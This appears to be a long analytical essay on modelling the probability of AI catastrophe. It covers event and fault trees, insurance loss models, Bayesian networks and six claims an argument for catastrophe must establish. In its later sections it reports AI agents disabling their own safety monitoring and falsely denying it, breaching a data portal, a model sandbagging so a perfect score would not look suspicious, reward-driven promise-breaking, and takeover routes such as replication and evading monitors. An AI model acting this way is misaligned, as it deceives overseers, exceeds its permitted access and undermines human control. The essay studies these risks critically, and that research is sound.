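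Invented stories can also make a risk feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about how a cut in science funding, or a cyberattack on satellites, would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same topic, this made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but for science funding by only 0.16. Imagining a day without satellites may teach people how much they depend on them, which is a good reason to want them protected, but it isn't evidence that an attack is likely.

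For AI, researchers could give everyone the same numbered argument and vary the evidence for its main premise, so that half the readers see strong evidence and half see weak evidence. Half of each group would also read a story that acts out the argument without adding any facts. Everyone would estimate the chance of catastrophe by any route, before and after, in the same answer format. Suppose (the numbers are invented) the average estimates rose by these amounts:

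| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Argument alone | 8 points | 2 points |
| Argument and story | 9 points | 8 points |

This would support the critics, because readers of the story would hardly notice whether the evidence was good. If the second row were 12 and 2 instead, the story would be helping people appreciate strong evidence. If it were 11 and 5, the story would add three points whatever the evidence, which could mean either that it was misleading people or that it was correcting an underestimate.

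Resolving that requires questions whose answers can be checked. Tversky and Kahneman could prove that some of their forecasters' averages were wrong, but nobody knows the correct probability of an AI catastrophe. Researchers could therefore add questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as whether a leading company will report the theft of a model. If people who read stories about such events made less accurate forecasts than people who read only the arguments, the stories would be doing harm. The researchers would need many such questions and should include some stories that end well, since reassuring stories can also mislead people. The experiment would need several thousand participants, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

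## Risk models that join scenarios to probabilities

People build risk models to show both what might happen and how likely it is, since a scenario or a probability alone gives readers only one of these. A risk model links hazards to harms by explicit causal paths and assigns probabilities or severities to them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that people mostly discuss extinction from AI in vague terms. Chin maps paths to six kinds of catastrophe, including sudden and gradual loss of control, but puts no numbers on them. Nuclear engineers have quantified such paths for fifty years.

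### Fault trees and event trees

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power plant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees together. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches at each point where a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

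Suppose a company's AI agent starts renting servers without permission to run copies of itself. (The numbers here are invented.) A monitoring program raises an alarm 90% of the time. After an alarm, the staff have an 80% chance of stopping the agent in time. If they don't stop it, the cloud provider still cuts it off 70% of the time when there was an alarm, but only 50% of the time when there wasn't, because an agent that can hide from the monitor is probably good at hiding from the provider too.

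| Alarm | Staff stop it | Provider cuts it off | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | Stopped early | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stopped late | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 12.6% |
| Yes | No | No | Copies spread | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 5.4% |
| No | No | Yes | Stopped late | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |
| No | No | No | Copies spread | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |

The copies spread in 10.4% of incidents, so with two incidents a year, they would spread about once every five years. The company can also use the tree to choose between precautions. A monitor that raised the alarm 95% of the time would lower the 10.4% to 8.2%. Training the staff to stop the agent in 90% of cases instead of 80% would lower it to 7.7%.

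A fault tree can explain the 10% chance that there is no alarm. Perhaps somebody has switched the monitor off (2%). Or perhaps the agent disguises what it is doing (20%) *and* the monitor fails to see through the disguise (40%), which together have a probability of 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. Either is enough to prevent an alarm, so if they are independent the total is

1 − (0.98 × 0.92) ≈ 0.10

Both diagrams contain only the failures that someone thought to include. If the agent persuades an employee to approve the extra servers, the monitor may not detect a problem, and the tree has no branch for this case.

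This is a much bigger problem for AI than for most machinery. Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these, and that an AI system can fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing an AI system's risk to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

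### Dark speculation

Once someone thinks of the persuaded employee, adding a branch to the tree is easy. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is about the branches nobody has thought of, because nobody can assign a probability to an event they haven't imagined. When a company tests a new drug, doctors may not know how often it damages the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to measure it. For advanced AI, the list of possible harms is incomplete. People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

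Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that "God alone knows". Writing a new scenario turns an event known only to God into an imagined one. They propose doing this systematically:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is over some period, and how large the losses would be if it happened.
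3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for real events as these occur.
4. The agency combines everything into a new estimate of the total risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on another story.

The idea comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions give the wind direction and name the neighbourhoods the cloud would reach, so each insurer can look up which of its customers are there.

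But the programme focuses mainly on losses, while Carpenter and colleagues also want a probability. An insurer can estimate the cost of a contaminated district from its own policies, but those policies contain no information about how often terrorists will build such a bomb. The precedent is therefore much stronger support for the proposal's loss estimates than for its probabilities.

### The loss model

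The mathematics comes from insurance and is called a compound Poisson process. Catastrophes arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th one, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If catastrophes arrive λ times a year on average, and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss is λξ a year.

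Suppose (with invented numbers again) that a kind of accident that has already happened occurs once in 50 years and costs $20 billion. Its expected cost is $0.4 billion a year. A much worse accident, which has been described only in a scenario, would occur once in 1,000 years and cost $2 trillion, so its expected cost is $2 billion a year. An analyst who considers only past events will report an expected cost of $0.4 billion a year instead of $2.4 billion.

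Carpenter and colleagues allow for an analyst who doesn't write scenarios but notices a fraction π of the imagined risk anyway. This analyst's estimate differs from that of the full process by

(π − 1)λξ

which is negative whenever π is less than 1. If π is 25%, the analyst leaves out three-quarters of the $2 billion, or $1.5 billion a year.

The formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, so any lower figure counts as a mistake, even one closer to the truth. The result therefore doesn't show that speculating makes people more accurate. If the worse accident really happens only once in 100,000 years, for example, its expected cost is $0.02 billion a year. The underwriters' $2 billion is then a hundred times too high, and the analyst's $0.5 billion is twenty-five times too high. Carpenter and colleagues add random errors to the estimated losses in one version of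 the model, but these errors average out to zero.

They accept that overly anxious underwriters could lead a regulator to ban something for no good reason. They think the process works best when the storytellers are anxious and the underwriters are calm. In that part of the model, they assume that underwriters estimate the frequency of imagined disasters more accurately as the disasters get larger. I find this hard to believe, since insurers have the least experience with the largest disasters.

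### Why detailed stories and separate teams?

Carpenter and colleagues want much more detail than prediction market questions usually contain, such as whether there will be a terrorist attack in Paris before a certain date. This is partly because underwriters can't estimate losses without knowing who and what is in danger. Detail also shows where somebody could intervene. One of their examples is an attack on the New York subway with a chemical weapon that an AI system helped to make. The scenario includes the attacker's request to the system, which shows that a rule requiring companies to watch for such requests would give the authorities a chance to prevent the attack.

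The same detail makes the probabilities harder to use, since a bomb at that corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. is far less likely than a similar attack somewhere in the country. Someone has to decide how much of the story is essential. Carpenter and colleagues raise this question but don't answer it. Stories can also overlap. If one describes an attack on a subway and another an attack on any public place in New York, adding their expected losses counts some attacks twice.

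The teams are separate because people who have spent weeks making a story convincing are badly placed to judge how likely it is. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can approach it sceptically and give it a very low probability. However, the professional forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment had no part in inventing the Polish invasion, and the added detail still raised their average estimate. A detailed story can therefore still sway the underwriters even when the teams are separate. One remedy would be to show the full story to half of the underwriters and ask the other half only about the general kind of event. A higher estimate for the story would show that something was wrong.

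Carpenter and colleagues list several other limitations. Catastrophes may not arrive independently, since one successful attack can inspire others, and damage to a power grid can spread to the financial system. Malicious people or a misaligned AI system could learn from published stories, and the AI might choose an attack that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some of the stories secret. The teams may also write mostly about dramatic events or ones that resemble the past.

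Nobody has yet applied the full process to AI, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. The process seems better suited to disasters that leave someone to pay for the damage. Their model requires average losses to be finite, and they warn against assigning an infinite loss to one imagined event and letting it determine the whole result. But they don't say what finite loss an underwriter should assign to human extinction.

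### An interactive version of Carlsmith's argument

Another way to combine scenarios with numbers is to start with the numbers. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, and presents software that can accept people's probability estimates. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), Martin, Chrisman and Englander used this work to turn Carlsmith's six-premise estimate into a model that anyone could run in a web browser. Users set a slider for each premise, compare their overall estimate with those of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, and click through a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect others.

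Martin and colleagues hoped this would help people on different sides talk to each other. They describe a long dispute about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after a model had focused the discussion on particular assumptions. AI is a harder case because two experts may assign probabilities of 15% and 80% to the same premise. Two meteorologists forecasting rain would very rarely differ that much.

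The model represents this disagreement by replacing each single probability with a spread of probabilities. Carlsmith's total is 5% when the model uses his own figures, but the median total falls to about 0.75% as the spread around each figure increases. Martin and colleagues explain that this drop does not mean the world is safer.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two premises to be true, and we give each a probability of 50%, so the probability of catastrophe is 25%. Now suppose we are unsure of those figures, and think the right one for each premise is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible combinations are equally likely, and their products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but the average is still 25%, and we should use the average. Using the median makes catastrophe look less likely. If we instead list the things that have to go right, the same mistake makes survival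 look less likely.

The average stays the same only if the two premises are independent. If the right figures are equally likely to be both 10% or both 90%, the product is either 1% or 81%, and the average rises to 41%. Martin and colleagues treat the estimates in their model as independent, though they admit that this is probably wrong.

Users can also give weight to broader comparisons, such as how often past predictions of extinction came true, or what happened to other species when humans arrived. If a user gets 10% from Carlsmith's stages and 2% from the comparisons, weighting them equally gives a combined estimate of 6%, and giving the stages three times as much weight gives 8%. The model makes the weights explicit but doesn't determine which are right.

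Scenarios proved useful for testing the stages. At a later workshop, participants thought through different ways AI might take over, including a quiet coup by manipulation and economic pressure, and a system that gained power by entirely legal means. They found that Carlsmith's step of a trillion dollars in damage fitted some of these scenarios badly, since a quiet takeover might do very little damage before it was complete. They also pointed out that some developers could succeed at alignment even if it is hard, so anyone judging the later steps has to consider futures in which aligned systems help defend people.

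A commenter on the post suggests that a model like this could satisfy Cowen's request. The commenter argues that technical steps can have technical models but political steps need war games and expert opinion, since nobody expects a mathematical model of whether Iran's leaders will decide to build nuclear weapons. That is reasonable for the political steps. But Cowen asked for the basic mechanics of the catastrophe, and a slider for whether misaligned systems will do great damage records an opinion without explaining how the damage would happen.

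### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues want to assess AI risk as rigorously as reactor safety, but without relying on failure rates that nobody has. They begin with a structured search for hazards, because most assessments focus on the same few well-known dangers. Assessors examine four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect.

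For each aspect, they imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system and hold everything else fixed. They might ask, for example, what new harms would become possible if the system were much better at planning but had no more access than it has now. They also consider both competence and incompetence, since an AI system can do harm by succeeding at something people don't want or by failing at something they do want. A very able planner that misunderstands a safety rule could combine the two.

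Next, the assessors trace paths from the system to harms, and from harms back to their possible causes. They give each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions at each stage. They then combine the results in a report card.

The probability bands are wide, often spanning a factor of ten, because nobody knows enough to justify exact figures. Multiplying such bands along a path makes the uncertainty much larger. If each of three steps has a conditional probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of the whole path is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator may want to treat those two risks very differently. The assessment still helps if it shows which step contributes most to the uncertainty, because somebody can then study that step.

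Wisakanto and colleagues accept that they give up depth for breadth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their list of aspects may well lead an assessor to the case of the agent that persuades an employee, since persuasion is an ability and an employee's approval is a kind of access, but the assessor still has to think of combining the two. Wisakanto and colleagues don't claim their examples of hazards are complete.

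### Scenario-based estimates and Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues compare two more recent proposals and report the views of 22 experts at a workshop on how to build such models. Both proposals come from people who also worked on the workshop paper.

The scenario-based approach, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, begins with a particular kind of attacker, target and method. It estimates how often attacks begin, how likely each one is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that without AI, criminals try a certain cyberattack 10 times a year, succeed 5% of the time, and do $20 million of damage when they succeed. The expected damage is

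10 × 0.05 × $20 million = $10 million a year

If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected damage rises by $30 million, from $10 million to $40 million. Experts use AI systems' scores on hacking tests to estimate these changes. Because they are unsure, they give ranges, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations of values from those ranges to show how much the total could vary.

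Krystal Jackson and colleagues developed the other approach, which uses Bayesian networks. In such a network, each variable is a point with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, the network updates everything connected to it. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is highly capable at hacking. Suppose also that the chance of a serious attack is 10% if it is highly capable and 1% if it isn't. The overall chance is

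0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 2.8%

Then the system breaks into a test network. Highly capable systems would do this 90% of the time, and others 30% of the time. The chance that it is highly capable is now

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

and the chance of a serious attack rises to about 4.9%. If a government had decided in advance that a company must stop and investigate at 4%, this test would have triggered the rule. The network's main purpose is to support decisions of this kind, while the scenario-based approach is better at showing how AI changes each step of an attack.

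In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs a table with 1,024 rows, which analysts have to fill in. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to model how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

### What the experts left open

The workshop did not settle which structure suits which risk. Adding detail to a model helps less than one might hope, because the number of possible relationships grows faster than the number of quantities. A model with 5 quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 quantities has 45. Most models avoid this problem by treating the quantities as independent, but an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Many models are also static and describe an attack on a defender who never adapts.

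There was more agreement that the field needs several models. People can be more confident in a result when models with different assumptions give similar answers, and when the answers differ, comparing the models shows which assumption matters. Two models might put the yearly damage at $10 million and $100 million but rank the same precaution as most helpful, which could be enough for a company choosing between precautions. When weather forecasters combine models, they can give more weight to those with better track records, but no model of an AI catastrophe has a track record.

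It is also unclear who should supply the estimates. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Superforecasters might replace some of these experts, but the workshop left open whether they can judge technical questions, such as how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. Some researchers ask language models to answer as experts would, which is cheap and gives answers that sometimes correlate well with those of human experts. But this correlation doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because the human experts may be wrong. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular, which is a bigger problem if a future system has a reason to understate the risk.

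Validation may be the hardest problem, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against, and the models are meant to prevent any from happening. The experts suggested testing parts of a model instead. Researchers can randomly give some novice hackers access to an AI system and measure how much better they do than those without it. Modellers can also vary each input to see whether the answer changes much. This can show that a model is fragile, but it can't show that a stable model is correct.

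The participants mostly agreed that modellers should keep a list of their assumptions and revise their models after important changes, such as the release of a more capable system, as well as on fixed dates.

### From misuse to loss of control

Jackson and colleagues concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cover only parts of the risk that people lose control of AI. The choice is understandable, because misuse gives modellers a baseline. Criminals were already attacking computers before AI could help them, so a modeller can estimate how often this happened and how AI changes the rate. This method doesn't work for a takeover by machines, because the historical rate is zero and multiplying it by any amount of added capability still gives zero.

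Modellers therefore have to build that estimate from the steps of a possible takeover, and some steps are much easier to measure than others. The company in the event tree could run drills to find out how often its monitor raises an alarm and how quickly its staff respond. But if it runs the drills with an honest system, it won't learn how often a deceptive one would escape notice. If a deceptive agent avoided the alarm 60% of the time instead of 10%, and nothing else changed, the chance that its copies spread would rise from 10.4% to 32.4%. Anyone who sees the tree can check which figure the company used and ask for the evidence behind it.

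## What a formal case for catastrophe would have to establish

We can ask for the evidence behind each step of a whole argument, just as we can for each figure in a company's event tree. Carlsmith, Dung and Bensinger divide up the route to existential catastrophe differently, but anyone who starts from misaligned AI has to establish roughly six claims, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

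| | Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody will build AI agents that can plan and act over long periods | Agents that do this reliably outside tests |
| 2 | Training gives some of them dangerous aims | Fully trained models that pursue such aims when nobody is grading them |
| 3 | These aims lead them to seek power once they are in use | Repeated cases of agents taking access or resources that their tasks don't require |
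| 4 | People fail to notice or correct this in time | Drills in which a deliberately deceptive system gets past real monitors and staff |
| 5 | The AI systems win | Tests of each ability a takeover requires, against defenders who also have AI |
| 6 | The result is permanent | An explanation of why survivors could never rebuild or regain control |

The more likely we conclude catastrophe is, the more sure we have to be of each claim. If all six claims had the same conditional probability, it would have to be 46% to give a 1% chance of existential catastrophe by this route, 89% to give a 50% chance, and more than 99% to give a 95% chance.

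### Capable agents with dangerous aims

The first claim has the best evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported in February that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Companies have released much better agents since then, and METR estimates that AI is already speeding up the research that produces them.

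Ability alone isn't enough, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a system can excel at mathematics or software and still have little influence on the world. Its influence also depends on what people connect it to, how long it runs, and how many steps it can take without human approval. Companies are expanding all three because an agent that can't run code or send a message is less useful.

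The evidence for dangerous aims is weaker. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) called it "concerning but inconclusive". The review found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but examples of systems that had learned the wrong goal were sparse and harmless. Several of the six existential risk researchers Hadshar interviewed said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern.

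Researchers have run many more experiments since. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as deception and self-preservation. Three of them independently rated whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a grade for the evidence rather than a probability, and gave six of the eight properties the same grade. No study scored highly on carrying over to real use.

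The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, and at least one grade looks out of date. Uuk and colleagues judged it weakly implausible that models have situational awareness, which includes knowing whether they are being tested. But Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5, a later model, treated a choice between graders and users as a test and answered accordingly.

The experiment on o3 by Højmark and colleagues is the best recent evidence about aims. In one part, they trained two copies of the same version of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. With a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke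 the promise 87% of the time, and the copy that had learned that it rewards honesty did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's belief about its grader therefore changed the rate by 78 percentage points late in training, but by only 16 points earlier.

This result is worrying, but it falls well short of establishing the second claim. These versions of o3 had no safety training, the researchers had planted the beliefs, and the trend appeared only on some tasks. More importantly, the claim requires a system to have an aim that conflicts with human control or survival, and to still pursue it when nobody is grading the system. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeker could behave badly in that situation because it would no longer have a grader to satisfy, and that in the extreme case it might try to seize control of the reward process. They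 didn't observe o3 doing this. Repeating the experiment on models with full safety training, in long tasks with no sign of a grader, would test the claim much more directly.

### From the laboratory to the outside world

In 2023, Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. OpenAI has since published cases that come closer. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. One agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety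 monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

Weakening a monitor is the kind of step that instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI suggested that this behavior could also be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that removes any obstacle to finishing its task will sometimes remove a monitor, even if it does not seek power for any other purpose.

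These explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test. An over-persistent agent should leave the monitor alone when the monitor isn't in the way, and have no reason to keep its extra access once the task is done. An agent that wants power should sometimes weaken the monitor even when this slows the task down, and try to keep the access for later. Researchers would also need to know how many cases OpenAI missed and how many times the agents ran, because 19 cases in ten thousand runs would be much more alarming than 19 in ten billion.

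In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Mueller (2025), a public policy scholar at Georgia Tech, objects more broadly to this part of the argument, saying that nobody has shown a process that leads from misalignment in the laboratory to autonomous AI, and that the idea of AGI distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. Mueller is right about what the experiments establish. Researchers can delete a copy of o3 that breaks a promise in a coding task, and the result doesn't explain how any copy would come to act beyond their control.

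A defender's best reply is that people give AI systems autonomy, so the systems don't have to develop it themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomy as a property of how people set up a system, and companies have commercial reasons to let their agents do more without approval. The agent that breached the Medicare portal did so without first having to break free of OpenAI. If a company trains a model with a hidden fault and then gives it internet access, the fault can have effects outside the laboratory with no further step.

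That answers part of Mueller's objection. But people can usually withdraw the autonomy they grant, and nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI couldn't switch its agents off. An argument for catastrophe still has to explain how people would lose that ability. Defenders sometimes say that nobody could demonstrate this without causing the catastrophe, which is true of the whole process, but researchers can safely test parts of it. For example, they can test whether an agent in a sealed copy of a company's network tries to keep permissions that its operator is taking away.

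### Correction and defeat

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

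Somebody at Anthropic did find out, though. Every published case of this kind is evidence both that a system misbehaved and that people noticed. The cases people missed can't be listed, but their number can sometimes be estimated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two independent monitors watch the same agents. The first finds 40 incidents and the second finds 50, including 20 that the first also found. The second monitor caught half of the first one's incidents, so it probably catches about half of all incidents, which would make the total about 100. Together they found 70, so about 30 went unnoticed. If the agents that fool one monitor usually fool the other, the number missed is higher.

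A high rate of missed incidents wouldn't be enough to establish the fourth claim. People would also have to miss the incidents that matter, or notice them and fail to act. Of the properties Uuk and colleagues assess, deception has the broadest evidence. Several independent studies found models that pretended to share their developers' goals or schemed against them. But Uuk and colleagues are unsure whether these models were deceiving anyone in pursuit of a goal or repeating a familiar pattern because of an artificial prompt.

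The evidence that AI would win a conflict with humanity is weaker still. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. They graded the property "speculative" because the studies had conflicting results. The evidence on persuasion came from narrow experiments. Persuading one volunteer in a study is also much easier than persuading a general whose colleagues and own AI systems are advising the opposite.

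Better evidence may be impossible to collect responsibly, because collecting it would mean letting a system spread across the real internet to find out whether anyone can stop it. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn against reading weak evidence as a sign that the ability is absent. This warning is fair, but someone who is 99% sure that AI would win still needs a reason for that confidence other than the difficulty of testing.

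### What makes a catastrophe permanent?

A disaster that killed a billion people would be the worst in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish such a disaster from three permanent outcomes, each of which needs its own explanation:

- **Extinction.** People live in widely scattered places, and some depend much less than others on electricity and trade. An argument for extinction has to explain why all of them would die.
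- **Irreversible collapse.** Survivors would have to lose the ability to rebuild for good. If they haven't recovered after a hundred years, that doesn't show that they never will.
- **Permanent disempowerment.** This might not involve a disaster at all, as in Christiano's story of gradually losing control. But handing over decisions is not enough while people can still reverse it.

Let *C* be a civilisation-scale disaster caused by AI, *E* any of the three permanent outcomes, and *Q* the probability of avoiding all three if the disaster happens. Then

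P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose such a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of leading to a permanent outcome. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a permanent outcome without a disaster, through gradual disempowerment. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.01, or 3%. Treating every disaster as permanent would give 11%, and leaving out gradual disempowerment would give 2%.

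Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging progress by *Q* alone. In this example, recoverable disasters account for eight of the ten percentage points of risk and permanent ones for two. If new safeguards cut the recoverable part by six points and the permanent part by half a point, the total chance of disaster would fall from 10% to 3.5%, and the chance of a permanent one from 2% to 1.5%. *Q* would drop from 80% to 57% even though the world had become safer.

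They don't put numbers on any of this, and they think the steps to a permanent outcome are the most uncertain part of the argument. The best reason to expect permanence is that a hostile AI system, unlike an asteroid or a plague, could keep working against the survivors. To do so, it would have to keep running without the people who maintained its power stations and chip factories, and it would need some reason to keep acting against the survivors.

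### Definitions and other routes

People can agree on all this evidence and still give different probabilities because they define the outcome differently. Uuk and colleagues say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the second definition and bases its incident response plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

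An agent that unexpectedly weakens its own monitoring arguably fits the first definition briefly, but not the second. An argument that starts with the first definition and ends with the second will seem to have much more evidence than it does. Müller and Cannon alleged a similar shift in the meaning of "intelligence".

A formal case also needs a conditional probability for each step, and grades such as "weakly plausible" can't replace those probabilities. Uuk and colleagues didn't model how their eight properties combine. A system that can lie well or copy itself, but not both, might be manageable. A system that can do both would be much more dangerous, so adding up separate grades could be badly misleading.

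The six claims also cover only one route to catastrophe. Estimating the total risk requires adding the risk from other routes, such as deliberate misuse, without counting any future twice. Someone arguing only about misaligned agents should say so, and shouldn't support their estimate with evidence about terrorists using chatbots. *Dark Speculation* proposes one way to look for routes that nobody has thought of.

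### What would count against it?

*Why They Disagree* suggests that evidence could help settle much of this dispute. It finds that guests on a popular podcast disagreed about existential risk mainly because they held different views about causes and the future, not different values or views of present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

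Pessimists sometimes make their view hard to test by saying that a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win. If so, good behaviour tells us little. But it can't tell us nothing if bad behaviour counts as evidence of danger. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, that dangerous models misbehave in tests 40% of the time, and that safe ones do so 10% of the time. If the model misbehaves, the chance that it is dangerous rises to

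(0.3 × 0.4)/(0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 63%

If it behaves well, the chance falls to

(0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22%

Anyone who becomes more worried when models fail a test has to become at least slightly less worried when they pass. The decrease is smaller than the increase, so a pessimist can reasonably remain worried after a model passes.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that models of catastrophic risk can also be tested against smaller disasters. Suppose a model of AI risk predicts that misaligned agents will cause ten incidents in 2028, each doing more than $100 million of damage, and that one such incident in a thousand would grow beyond anyone's control. If 2028 passed with none, the first prediction would almost certainly be wrong, since the chance of seeing none when we expect ten independent incidents is about 1 in 22,000. If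 there were ten, the first prediction would have passed a serious test, but we would still know almost nothing about whether the one-in-a-thousand estimate was right.

A pessimist's estimate should also fall if safety training removed the effect that Højmark and colleagues found, including when nothing in the model's input suggests that it is being monitored. The same is true if monitors caught nearly every deceptive system that researchers planted in tests, even as the systems improved. Sceptics should also say in advance what evidence would change their minds. For someone who accepts Mueller's objection, that evidence could be an agent that keeps itself running for weeks after its developers have tried to shut it down.

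### The Los Alamos calculation

Scientists have made a formal case about a possible end of the world before, when they argued that an atomic bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire. During the Manhattan Project, some of them worried that the explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the energy from this might make the surrounding air fuse as well. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists explained why this would not happen.

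They compared how fast reactions in hot air would produce energy with how fast the air would radiate it away. The fire could spread only if the gains were larger than the losses. When they didn't know a number, they chose a value that made a fire more likely. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, for example, so they assumed that this happened practically whenever two nuclei touched. The losses were still larger than the gains. The margin became narrow at extremely high temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could produce them. Even so, they recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

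The lack of precedent for an AI catastrophe doesn't by itself rule out a calculation, since the fire had no precedent either. But the scientists could use well-tested physics to work out how hot electrons lose energy, and predictions of an AI system's aims have no such support. Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula that looks a little like the energy balance. It subtracts people's ability to control AI from AI's capabilities, but they call it conceptual shorthand because neither quantity has an agreed scale.

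The case for catastrophe could still borrow the method of choosing assumptions unfavourable to its own conclusion. Scientists who wanted to show that the bomb was safe used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Someone who wants to show that catastrophe is nearly certain should likewise assume careful companies, slow progress and good monitoring, and then show that catastrophe would still follow. Yudkowsky and Soares attempt part of this when they argue that a slow takeoff wouldn't save us. An argument that works only if companies are reckless and progress is sudden shows only that catastrophe would follow under those conditions.

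Experts can make mistakes even when they understand the theory and know how much is at stake. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 bomb test that designers from Los Alamos expected to release the energy of 4–8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, Ord and colleagues point out, they are really giving its probability if their argument is right. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. For a probabilistic argument, this means that its theory and model are good enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. Then

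P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

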